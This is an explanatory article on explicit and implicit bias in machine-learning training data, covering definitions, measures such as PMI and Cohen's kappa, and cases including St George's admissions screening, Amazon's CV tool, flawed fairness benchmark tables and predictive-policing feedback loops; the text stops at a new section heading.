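# Explicit and implicit bias in machine-learning training datasets: what research has documented

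## What bias in a training dataset is and how it gets there

A training dataset is the collection of examples from which a machine-learning model learns, such as past loan applications, arrest records, photographs, web pages or people's ratings of a chatbot's answers. Bias in such a dataset is a systematic skew in how the records represent or treat groups of people, for instance by sex, race, age, language or country. Banks, police forces, photographers and internet users made most of these records for their own purposes, and the records reflect their makers' habits. Some bias is visible in a single record, as when an image category has a slur for a name. Researchers find other bias only by counting across many records, as when nearly nine in ten biographies in a collection are about men.

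In the simplest form of training, each example pairs a description with a label, the answer that the model has to predict. For a loan model, the description might include income, property and credit history, and the label might be "approve" or "refuse". In *Bias in Machine Learning*, Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020) describe training as a search through a family of mathematical functions for the one whose outputs are closest to the labels, usually measured by the sum of the squared differences. Language models can learn without human labels, by predicting words from the words near them. Either way, training keeps patterns that reduce the error, whether or not the builders wanted the model to learn them. If every photograph of a snowmobile also shows snow, the model may learn to rely on the snow and miss a snowmobile parked indoors. If loan officers used to refuse people from certain districts,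 the model can learn to rely on the district in the same way. Deleting race from the records does not solve this, because an area code can stand in for race. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) write in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that models reproduce unfair patterns "to the extent that they are predictive".

### Explicit and implicit

Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), which later research still draws on, defines a biased computer system as one that "systematically and unfairly" discriminates against some individuals or groups in favour of others. A program that refuses credit to people who persistently leave bills unpaid discriminates systematically but on reasonable grounds, so it is not biased. A program that gives an applicant a bad rating because of a one-off glitch treats that person unfairly but not systematically, so it is not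 biased either. A program that marks down everyone with an ethnic surname is biased because it discriminates both systematically and unfairly.

Friedman and Nissenbaum classify bias by its source. Technical bias comes from design constraints, such as a screen too small to list every flight, which leads travellers to overlook the flights at the bottom of the ranking. Emergent bias appears in use, when the people using a system have different abilities or values from those its designers had in mind. Preexisting bias, the kind that matters most for training data, predates the system and has its roots in "social institutions, practices, and attitudes". They say it can enter explicitly, through the conscious efforts of people or institutions, or implicitly and unconsciously, even when everyone involved means well.

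Psychologists drew a related distinction at about the same time. *Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) traces it to a 1995 paper by Anthony Greenwald and Mahzarin Banaji. Explicit bias is a preference that people recognise in themselves and deliberately express, while implicit bias is one they are typically unaware of. Researchers ask people about explicit bias directly but infer implicit bias, most often from reaction times in the Implicit Association Test. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that people who profess egalitarian views often show bias on the indirect measure, that the direct and indirect measures correlate only weakly, and that psychologists have long disputed what the test captures.

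Bias in a dataset is explicit when a single record, label or rule visibly shows group-based hostility or unequal treatment. It is implicit when the skew appears only once someone counts the records, compares them or checks them against an outside reference. These definitions don't refer to attitudes or reaction times because a dataset has neither. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) averaged the sentiment of sentences containing various demographic terms across several large text collections. For most terms the average was neutral or weakly positive, but sentences with the word "black" were more negative in every collection analysed. The word also names a colour, and the averages include both uses. Still, the pattern is an example of implicit bias because a reader could go through thousands of these sentences one at a time without noticing it.

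In this sense, the distinction between explicit and implicit bias does not depend on intent. A clerk may deliberately discard applications from a minority, but the resulting bias is implicit because only a count will reveal the gap. An insult in a label is explicit even if the labeller typed it without thinking.

Other authors use the terms "explicit" and "implicit" differently. In research on language models, explicit bias often means bias a model shows when asked directly, and implicit bias means bias that appears under indirect questioning. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) warns that this difference in method does not necessarily match the psychological distinction. In *ImplicitBBQ* (2026), a test of language models, a question is explicit if it names a social group and implicit if it only hints at the group through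 cues. Findings of "implicit bias" in different papers may therefore be largely unrelated.

### Routes into a dataset

Bias can enter at every step of creating a dataset, starting with who is included in the records. Hellström and colleagues cite Street Bump, an app that used a phone's motion sensor to report damaged roads to the city. Smartphones were unevenly distributed across the city's districts, so the reports were too. Even a sample that matches the population's proportions can serve a small group badly. Suresh and Guttag (2019) note in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* that a group making up 5% of the population will supply 5% of the examples, which may be too few for a model to learn from.

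After deciding whom to include in a dataset, its creators choose what to measure about them. Lenders judge applicants partly by the loans they have already repaid, but some of these measures cover only loans from formal banks. Mitchell and colleagues point out that such measures may understate how reliably members of immigrant communities repaid, because these communities, at least historically, did more of their borrowing informally. A proxy is a recorded quantity that stands in for the one that matters, as arrests do for crimes and medical spending does for illness. Random errors in a proxy do limited harm because they cancel out given enough data, but errors that are more frequent for one group, or that lean in a particular direction for it, do lasting harm because a larger dataset repeats them.

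A model's builders also have to choose which label it should predict. A university that wants to admit students who will be "successful" has no direct measure of success, so the builders may use grade-point average instead. Suresh and Guttag argue that grades leave out other signs of success, which some groups of students may be more likely to show.

When people label training data by hand, the model learns their judgments as the correct answers. In *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of a widely used hate-speech dataset. They report that crowdworkers marked tweets in African American Language (the rule-governed variety of English that many African Americans speak) as "offensive" nearly twice as often as tweets of parallel meaning in Standard American English.

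Finally, bias can come from missing records. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but it cannot find out whether the applicants it refused would have done so, and a model of repayment usually leaves those applicants out. Mitchell and colleagues describe the two usual remedies, both of which are unreliable. The builders can extend the model to kinds of applicant absent from its training data, or they can assume that the earlier refusals were right.

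The remedy for a skew depends on how it entered the data. Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues who each try to fix a model by collecting more data on women. The first is building a smile detector that misses too many women's smiles, and adding pictures of women improves it. The second is building a model, trained on human ratings, to predict the suitability of job candidates, and it scores women low. Adding records of women doesn't help him, because the new ratings come from the same source and repeat the skew.

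### Three basic measures

The simplest measure of bias compares a group's share of the dataset with its share of a reference population, such as the people counted in a census. Wagner, Garcia and colleagues (2015), in *It's a Man's Wikipedia?*, took a list of notable people from Freebase, a public database, and found 109,481 Wikipedia articles about them. Of these, 12,685 (11.6%) were about women. If half the reference population is female, that is less than a quarter of women's proportionate share.

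Zhang and colleagues reduce such comparisons to a single number, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For each group, one multiplies its share of the dataset by the logarithm of that share divided by the reference share, and then adds up the results. For the Wikipedia articles this gives

0.116 × ln(0.116 / 0.5) + 0.884 × ln(0.884 / 0.5) ≈ 0.33,

where zero would mean a perfect match.

Women's share of the population is one defensible standard, but there are others. Wagner and colleagues asked whether Wikipedia's editors neglect women who are already notable, so they took a list of notable people and compared the proportion of women who had an article with the proportion of men who did. Women were slightly more likely to have an article. The same was true of two other lists, though the differences were not significant. The researchers acknowledge that the lists have faults. If a list includes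 only extremely famous women but also less famous men, the women will have better coverage. Freebase, one of the lists, also took some of its data from Wikipedia, so it is not a fully independent check.

Whether a dataset under-represents a group can depend on the population it is compared with. Kay, Matuszek and Munson, in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations* (2015), compared the top 100 Google image results for a range of occupations in July 2013 with US labour statistics. Women were 11% of the people in the results for "CEO" but 27% of actual US chief executives, according to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), so the results under-represented them. Suresh and Guttag cite a narrower group, the heads of the Fortune 500 (a list of the largest US companies), 5% of whom were women in 2018. Compared with that group, the same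 results show women at more than double their actual share, though the years differ, so this comparison is only illustrative. The choice between the two comparisons depends on whether "CEO" means the head of any company or the head of a very large one, which counting cannot settle. *What does it mean to be "representative"?* (2022) recommends that researchers clearly define the target population whenever they call a sample representative, whatever they mean by the term.

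A mismatch with the real world may even be deliberate. WinoBias, a set of test sentences about 40 occupations, gives each occupation 2.5% of the sentences so that common occupations don't dominate the test. In US labour statistics, teachers, the most common, have a 6.9% share. Zhang and colleagues calculate a divergence of 0.16 between WinoBias and the real workforce.

Shares reveal who is in a dataset. To find out what the dataset associates with them, researchers count co-occurrences, the number of times that two things appear together. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares that number with what chance would produce:

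PMI(x, y) = log [ p(x, y) / ( p(x) × p(y) ) ].

In a hypothetical collection of 10,000 passages, the word "nurse" appears in 100 and a female word such as "she" appears in 2,000. If the two were independent, they would be expected to share 20 passages. They share 60, three times as many, so the PMI is ln 3, or about 1.1. Male words appear in 3,000 passages and share 15 with "nurse", half the 30 expected by chance, so that PMI is ln 0.5, or about −0.7. The gap between the two scores is about 1.8, or ln 6, because "nurse" is six times as likely to appear in a passage with a female word (3%) as in one with a male word (0.5%).

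Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021) ran this calculation on English Wikipedia in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, counting words within a ten-word window of each other. They found "nurse" 3.73 times as likely near female words as near male ones. Their method also gives a margin of error, which depends mostly on the smallest counts. In the invented collection, only 15 passages link "nurse" to male words, so the sixfold ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.4 to 10.6. PMI is especially erratic for rare words, and *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), which used it to look for gender stereotypes, kept only words that appeared with a query term at least three times. A text can also have a PMI of zero and still contain stereotypes. WinoBias pairs every occupation equally often with "he" and "she", so its PMI is zero throughout, yet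 in half of its sentences the pronoun refers to the person the stereotype would suggest.

Labels need a different check, which is whether two people would give the same item the same label. Raw agreement overstates how reliable the raters are, because even people who label at random will sometimes agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give an example in which two obstetricians judge 20 fetal heart traces. They agree on 17, a proportion of 0.85. One doctor calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.30 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.52.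 Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or 0.69.

Kappa's correction for chance agreement matters most when one label is rare. If two raters each mark 5% of online comments as toxic and never pick the same comment, they agree on 90% of the comments, but their kappa is about −0.05, slightly worse than chance. A low kappa suggests that the category is vague or that the raters see the material differently. Even a high kappa is limited evidence that the labels are sound, since raters who share a prejudice will also agree.

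### Skew and unfairness

These numbers don't show whether a skew is unfair. In *Managing bias and unfairness in data for decision support*, Balayn, Lofi and Houben (2021) treat bias as purely statistical, a systematic difference in labels between classes of records, and leave people to judge whether the difference is a problem. For example, a model that predicts reoffending should give higher scores to people who do reoffend, and a difference by T-shirt colour would not matter, but a difference by race might be a serious problem. *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021) likewise uses "bias" for the factual difference and "fairness" for the moral question. Friedman and Nissenbaum instead make the moral judgement part of the definition of bias, so they don't count a harmless skew as bias.

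The two usages differ on whether accurate records of an unequal society are biased. Mitchell and colleagues separate statistical bias, a mismatch between the data and the world as it is, from societal bias, which consists of objectionable social structures that the data accurately record. They argue that perfectly measured crime figures would have no statistical bias but would still have societal bias, because crime rates reflect social arrangements, including how crime is defined. The nurse example is similar. Valentini and colleagues found a correlation of 0.69 between an occupation's female association in Wikipedia and women's actual share of that occupation in the United States, so a good part of the skew in the text reflects the labour market. If a hiring model learned that association and marked down men who applied for nursing jobs, it would discriminate systematically and unfairly,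 so Friedman and Nissenbaum would call it biased even if the text it learned from was accurate.

Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski (2023), in *A survey on bias in machine learning research*, reject this usage. They define bias as systematic error, so a real, properly measured difference between populations does not count, "no matter how prejudicial or unfair" it may be. This definition is useful in practice because an error has a correct value to aim for, and because a medical diagnosis should take some differences between the sexes into account. But the distinction is hard to maintain. Their own summary of biases in data collection, which follows an earlier review, includes historical bias, which by definition remains even when measurement is perfect.

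A third position is that societal bias is real but predictions should not be adjusted for it. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (2021) argues that a model should record existing injustice accurately, so that a "(hopefully) benevolent decision-maker" can correct for it in the rule that turns predictions into decisions. This is persuasive for a bank, which can set its lending policy separately from its risk predictions. It is less persuasive for an image search or a text generator, whose output goes straight to the user. There the correction has to happen in the data or the system. Suresh and Guttag report, for example, that Google changed its image results for "CEO" to show more women.

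How engineers can correct bias depends on whether the labels are wrong or accurately record an unequal world. In the experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), when the labels were wrong for one group, requiring equal rates of favourable predictions across groups reduced unfairness on every group measure. When the labels accurately reflected real inequality, engineers had to make trade-offs between remedies. Deciding which case applies requires knowing how the records were produced and having a view of what a fair society would look like.

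## Admissions, hiring and credit records

Schools, employers and banks keep records of whom they selected, and these records can serve as labels for training a program to make future selections. The program may learn the earlier selectors' preferences along with their judgement. An early and well-documented case comes from a London medical school.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean of St George's, was one of the assessors who read application forms and decided whom to interview. They rejected about three-quarters of applicants at this stage, and about 70% of interviewees received an offer. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, Franglen wrote a program to save the assessors time and to remove inconsistencies between them. He completed it in 1979, and that year both the program and the assessors graded the applicants. By 1982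 the program was doing all the initial screening.

The application form did not ask about race, so the program classed people as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their names and places of birth. A non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by 3 on average. Joe Collier, a senior lecturer, discovered this by chance in November 1986, when he came across an administrator processing forms. Collier (2020) recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* that he asked the administrator to enter one candidate as a white man and then as a non-white woman. High scores were bad, and the candidate's score rose from 19 to 37. The school would have interviewed the man and rejected the woman. The 18-point difference fits the 15 and 3 points in IEEE Spectrum's account, although the magazine describes them as deductions.

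Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality, a British public body with powers under the Race Relations Act. The Commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. Four days later, according to Hansard's *St. George's Medical School* (1988), a minister told Parliament that the school accepted the allegations of bias as proven. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) wrote in *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial, that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out*, gives the same maximum but for non-Caucasian candidates alone, so it is unclear whether the figure includes white women. Sixty is 3% of the applicants, but the school interviewed about 500 people a year. At the usual rate of success, 60 more interviews would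 have produced about 40 offers.

The more detailed accounts of St George's suggest that Franglen wrote the program's rules by hand, though later writers often treat it as an early case of machine learning. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, wrote that the hospital "trained an algorithm" on its staff's evaluations. Lowry and Macpherson say that Franglen analysed how the staff made their choices, wrote the program and modified it until it matched the selection panel. When colleagues questioned the use of names and birthplaces, he said he had derived the rules from data on earlier admissions. Neither the editorial nor IEEE Spectrum describes an automatic procedure for calculating the weights. Still, Franglen did roughly what a training algorithm does, adjusting the rules by trial and error to reduce the mismatch with past decisions.

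Lowry and Macpherson report a 90–95% correlation between the program's gradings and the panel's, while IEEE Spectrum reports that the program agreed with the panel 90 to 95% of the time. If IEEE Spectrum's figure refers to decisions to interview or reject, and the program and the panel each rejected three-quarters of applicants, they would have agreed on 62.5% of applicants by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be between 0.73 and 0.87. Lowry and Macpherson conclude that the program only reproduced the panel's bias and added none of its own. That is probably right, given how Franglen built it, but the high overall match doesn't prove it, because a program could treat a small group more harshly than the panel did and still agree with the panel about nearly everyone.

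A count of students with non-European names would not have exposed the problem, because they made up about 12% of students at St George's, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many of the candidates whom the program marked down got good exam results and entered through clearing, which fills leftover places each summer. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-Caucasian entrants and 11% of Caucasian entrants. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) point out in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* that differences between schools in their share of ethnic minority students cannot show discrimination, because they do not show how equally qualified applicants fared.

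When people made the decisions, the bias was implicit, because no one reading a single rejection could tell whether the applicant's name had mattered. The program turned that bias into an explicit rule, which Collier could test by changing two entries on a screen.

### Amazon's CV-ranking tool

The best-known case from hiring has no such rule to inspect, and the public evidence for it comes largely from one Reuters report. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) drew on five anonymous people familiar with the project. They said that from 2014 a team at Amazon built programs to score job applicants from one to five stars. The team made 500 models for particular jobs and locations and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs, which had been submitted over ten years, mostly by men.

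By 2015 Amazon had realised that its models did not score men and women neutrally for software and other technical jobs. The models marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. They also favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured". Amazon edited the programs to treat the penalised terms neutrally, but the sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. The company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017.

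Dastin's report contains no data, effect sizes or count of the women affected. The tool apparently did not take sex as an input, since it penalized words associated with women, but Dastin does not say so outright. The sources said that recruiters looked at the tool's recommendations but did not rely solely on them. Amazon replied that recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates", but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Bias may not have been the main reason the project ended, because the models also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs and gave almost random results.

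The report also omits what the models were trained to predict. If they predicted whether Amazon had hired each person, a shortage of women among the applicants would not by itself explain the penalty, because if Amazon had hired women and men with similar CVs at the same rate, the word "women's" would not have helped the models predict who was hired. If the models instead rewarded resemblance to past applicants, the shortage alone could have produced the penalty. The case is therefore good evidence that a model can pick up sex from ordinary words, but weak evidence about how Amazon's recruiters had treated women.

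### Past decisions as labels

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2014) describe how algorithms inherit "the prejudices of prior decision makers". An invented example shows how this happens even when groups are equally qualified. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply to a school. In each group, 100 people get each score from 1 to 10 on an entrance test that measures merit perfectly. The school's panel has always admitted members of A who score at least 6 and members of B who score at least 8. It therefore admits 500 people from A and 300 from B, because it accepts applicants from A who scored 6 or 7 and rejects applicants from B with the same scores.

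A model now learns to predict the panel's decisions, and it admits every applicant who had at least a 50% chance of being admitted by the panel. If the records include each applicant's group, the model learns both thresholds and copies the panel exactly. If they contain only the test score, the model admits everyone who scored 6 or 7, regardless of group, because the panel admitted half of the applicants with those scores.

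Real records usually have more columns. Suppose they also list the applicant's home district, and that 90% of group A live in the north of the city and 90% of group B in the south, regardless of score. The panel admitted 180 of the 200 northerners who scored 6 or 7, but only 20 of the 200 southerners with the same scores. The model learns to admit northerners who score at least 6 and southerners who score at least 8.

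| What the model can see | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Agreement with the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score and group | 50% | 30% | 100% |
| Score only | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Score and district | 48% | 32% | 98% |

Including the district in the data restores four-fifths of the original gap, even though the data doesn't record anyone's group. The usual test, which compares a model's output with past decisions, gives engineers a reason to keep the district because it raises accuracy from 90% to 98%. The model that treats the two groups equally appears to be the least accurate of the three, because the test counts every departure from the panel's double standard as an error.

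An engineer could delete the district too, but other columns may carry the same information, just as verbs such as "executed" were linked to sex in the CVs used to train Amazon's models. Some of these columns may also be legitimate grounds for a decision. Barocas and Selbst, quoted in a Jotwell review, argue that in certain contexts builders "will never be able to disentangle legitimate and proscribed criteria".

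### Outcomes that nobody observed

One remedy is to stop predicting the panel's decisions and predict a result instead, such as whether a student graduates or a borrower repays. The trouble is that results exist only for the people who got the place or the loan. Researchers call these selective labels, and *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) puts the problem in one line:

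Y = Z × Y*.

Y* is the true outcome, for example 1 if the person would graduate and 0 if not. Z is 1 if the school admitted the person and 0 if it did not. Y is the outcome that appears in the records. A rejected applicant has a Y of 0 regardless of Y*, and so looks the same in the records as an admitted student who did not graduate.

Suppose that applicants to the invented school would graduate if, and only if, they scored 6 or more. If the builders treat each 0 as a failure, the "graduates" in their data are exactly the people the panel admitted, and the model learns the double standard again. If the builders leave out the rejected applicants, the data contain 800 graduates and no failures, and so provide no evidence that an applicant who scored 2 would struggle, and none about members of group B who scored 6 or 7.

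The gap is harder to fill when decision-makers used information that nobody recorded. A loan officer may have approved a few weak applications because the applicants made a good impression in person. Their repayments are then a poor guide to how refused applicants with the same paperwork would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows, for particular measures of error, that the data can then only narrow a model's accuracy and fairness to a range. An exact estimate requires assuming that selection was unrelated to the outcome among people with the same recorded characteristics, and that every kind of applicant had some chance of selection. The invented school violates the second assumption because it never admitted a member of group B with a 6 or a 7.

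In *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) report that standard corrections for skewed samples often fail, even when the records contain everything the deciders knew. They propose filling part of the gap in the data with cases on which experts decide consistently. This is reasonable where experts agree because of what they know, as they might when diagnosing patients. It would have been risky at St George's, because assessors can also agree out of shared prejudice.

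Selective labels affect the testing of models as well as their training. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research on lending algorithms in which tests on approved applicants systematically misrepresented both accuracy and fairness for all applicants. A bank's model could therefore look fair when tested on approved applicants but be unfair to the people the bank turns away. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the general problem that the data for judging a new system come from the decision process it is supposed to improve. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists examples beyond banks and schools, in child welfare, financial auditing and wildlife conservation.

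### Faults in the standard research tables

Many researchers who design fairer models have tested them on the same few public datasets. Fabris and colleagues surveyed 558 papers on algorithmic fairness from 2014 to mid-2021 for *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). They counted 118 uses of Adult, a table of US incomes, and 35 of German Credit, a table of bank loans.

German Credit describes 1,000 loans that a bank in southern Germany made between 1973 and 1975. It has selective labels because it covers only people who received a loan. Its compilers also deliberately included a far higher share of bad loans than the bank actually had, 300 of the 1,000. In 2019 Ulrike Grömping traced a series of mistakes in the dataset's list of codes. The code for foreign workers was reversed, so fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. Fabris and colleagues note that this did not change numerical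 results, because a model treats the codes as arbitrary symbols, but it could mislead anyone trying to explain a model's decisions.

The error in the column for sex and marital status did more damage. The original list implied that each code in this column referred to only one sex. The corrected version, the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), shows that single men share a code with women who are or have been married, so researchers cannot recover a borrower's sex. Many had already used the column to measure sex discrimination, and some continued to do so after the correction. Fabris and colleagues call such experiments "noisy at best".

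Adult has better origins. It comes from the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey of March 1994, for which trained interviewers questioned a sample designed to represent the population. Its weakness is the label, which is whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of individual income in 1994, but the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. A rule that predicted that no woman earned more than $50,000 would therefore have been right about 89% of the time. A standard model was 85% accurate overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Its accuracy was higher for these two groups largely because so few of their members earned more than $50,000, so the difference doesn't show that the model serves them better.

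To see how much the income threshold mattered, Ding and colleagues rebuilt the table from census records with exact incomes and varied the threshold from $6,000 to $70,000. The measured unfairness of a model changed substantially, and so did the accuracy lost in reducing it. Requiring equal rates of positive predictions across groups lowered accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000, about the median income, than with one near $50,000. A researcher who tested a method only on the original table, which used $50,000, could therefore conclude that fairness requires little loss of accuracy.

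Ding and colleagues built replacements from newer census surveys, including an income table with 1.66 million people. They found that the effects of fairness methods varied greatly from state to state and that larger datasets did not necessarily reduce the disparities between groups. Researchers still use the old tables alongside the new ones. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis on reliable machine learning, includes the original Adult and the corrected German table because they "arguably serve as a *de facto* benchmark". Because both have known problems, it also includes tasks from the replacement for Adult.

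## Police and court records

A school's admissions file at least lists everyone who applied. A police database lists only the offences that somebody noticed and an officer wrote down, so its contents depend on where officers patrol, whom they arrest and which victims call them. For a given district and type of crime,

recorded offences = true offences × chance of detection,

where detection covers every step from the act to the entry in the database. Suppose that people in Northside and Southside each commit 1,000 drug offences a year, and that police detect 2% of them in Northside and 10% in Southside. The database will show 20 offences in Northside and 100 in Southside. A model trained on it will rate Southside's drug problem as five times worse, and more years of data from the same police force won't help.

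Drug buyers have no reason to report their purchases, so whether police detect this crime depends mostly on where officers look. Detection of a burglary depends mostly on whether the victim calls the police. According to *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims and witnesses supply around 80% of crime reports and police on the scene about 6%.

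### Drug arrests in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) compared police drug records in Oakland, California, with an estimate of drug use that did not come from the police. They estimated the number of drug users in each square of a grid laid over the city by combining the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents whose characteristics match census data. The estimated rate of drug use was fairly even across Oakland, but drug arrests in 2010 clustered in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes. These neighbourhoods had about 200 times as many drug arrests as areas outside the clusters.

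Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's crime-prediction algorithm on the police records. PredPol sold such software to police forces and had published its method in a peer-reviewed journal. The algorithm, which comes from earthquake research, assumes that each crime temporarily raises the chance of another nearby, as an earthquake raises the chance of aftershocks. It uses only the type, place and time of past crimes. For each day of 2011 it predicted a drug-crime rate for every square, and the researchers counted how often it flagged each square for extra patrols. It mostly flagged squares that the records already over-represented. Black residents would have experienced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races. The algorithm had no data on anyone's race, but the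 locations of past arrests in Oakland indirectly provided much of that information.

PredPol objected that its software does not predict drug crimes. Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* quotes a company representative explaining that these crimes can be "selectively enforced in different neighborhoods". PredPol thereby concedes the point about drug records but leaves open whether records of other crimes are better. Other critics argued that PredPol trains on crime reports, not arrests. Lum answered in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the Oakland data also included drug incidents that did not lead to an arrest.

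The estimate of drug use is the weakest part of the study because it places offences where users live, though some people buy and use drugs elsewhere. Lum replied that most drug use happens indoors, in homes or at social gatherings, and that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, which is more likely than dealing to occur near home. An estimate based on national survey data could still miss a street market in West Oakland. But the recorded gap is 200 to 1, so even if drug offences were actually ten times as common in the two clusters, police would have to be 20 times as likely to detect them there.

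### Patrols that create their own evidence

Lum and Isaac's main simulation assumed that extra patrols would find no extra crime. In a second simulation, police observed 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent them, and the additional crimes were fed back into the algorithm. Its predictions became increasingly concentrated on the squares it was already targeting. The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows how this feedback can arise but does not measure how strong it is in a real police force.

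Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, analysed this mechanism mathematically. In their simplest model, one officer covers two districts and visits one each day, chosen at random with probability proportional to the number of incidents already on record there. The officer records any crime they find in that district, and nobody records anything in the other district that day.

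Suppose that an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to either district, but that A starts with 60 records and B with 40. The average results over 1,000 days are:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting records | 60 | 40 |
| Days patrolled | 600 | 400 |
| New incidents found | 60 | 40 |
| New incidents kept after the correction | 24 | 24 |

Without the correction, the records are still split 60 to 40, although the districts are equally safe. The new data reflect only where the officer went, so they seem to confirm the old data. In any single run, the split drifts at random and eventually settles at a value that depends on the starting records and chance.

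If crime rates differ, the feedback loop exaggerates the difference. Ensign and colleagues prove that when an officer finds crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B, B's share of the patrols eventually approaches 100%. But if each district starts with 50 records, B's share on the average path takes about 67,000 days, or 184 years, to reach even 60%.

The feedback loop runs much faster when officers find several incidents a day and old records expire. Ensign and colleagues simulated this with Lum and Isaac's figures for Oakland, giving each record a 1% chance of deletion after every round. One district began with 609 recorded drug incidents and the other with 7, although their estimated daily incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.36. Within 1,000 simulated days, the model was sending officers only to the district with more crime. Dividing officers in proportion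 to crime would have sent 61% of them there.

Their correction discards more of the incidents found in heavily patrolled places. An incident found in one district stays in the data with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. In the example, this filter keeps 40% of A's 60 new incidents and 60% of B's 40, which leaves 24 each and correctly shows the districts as equal. The filter also worked with PredPol's algorithm, which did not have to be changed. In simulations, its predictions then hovered around the correct split, though they were still noisy.

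Real police data also include reports from the public, which arrive whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues stress that these reports weaken the loop but do not remove it. Their formula suggests that the remaining error can be modest. In a comparison of the two Oakland districts with the most incidents, with reports and police discoveries weighted equally, the top district receives 59.9% of the patrols, while its correct share is 56.7%. This calculation assumes that the public reports crime at the same rate everywhere. The correction removes only the effect of how often police visit, so if officers in A arrest people for conduct that officers in B ignore, the filtered data will still show more crime in A.

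### The Los Angeles trial

Evidence from actual patrols is more reassuring. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) analysed arrests from an experiment in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 boxes, each 500 by 500 feet, to patrol when they had time. Either an algorithm or a human crime analyst, selected at random each day, chose the boxes, and the officers did not know which. The target crimes were burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

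The racial make-up of those arrested did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days, across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). Total arrests in each division were unchanged or slightly lower on algorithm days. Officers made about twice as many arrests inside the algorithm's boxes as inside the analysts', but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. As a share of crimes, arrests were about the same on both kinds of day in two divisions. In the third, Foothill, they were lower on algorithm days (8.5%) than on analyst days (14.9%).

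The trial is good evidence that the software did not make arrests in Los Angeles more skewed than the analysts' maps did. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot show whether arrests were already skewed under both. They also lacked data on stops and searches that did not end in an arrest, and they warn that the result may not apply to software that predicts drug crimes or uses arrests as input. The design was poorly suited to detecting a slow feedback loop because the two sets of maps were used on different days in the same divisions, so any distortion of the crime records could have affected both.

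The researchers also had ties to the product. The news organisation The Markup (2021) attributes the study to PredPol's founders. The R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing* notes that a 2015 paper on field trials in Los Angeles and Kent, England, had several authors with a financial stake in the company.

A trial in Pittsburgh also casts doubt on the feedback loop, because extra patrols there led to few arrests. According to results cited in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021), officers made four arrests in 20,000 hot-spot patrols, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones. If patrols mostly deter crime, they add few records to feed the loop. However, a randomised trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no statistical evidence that crime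 fell.

### Crimes that victims report

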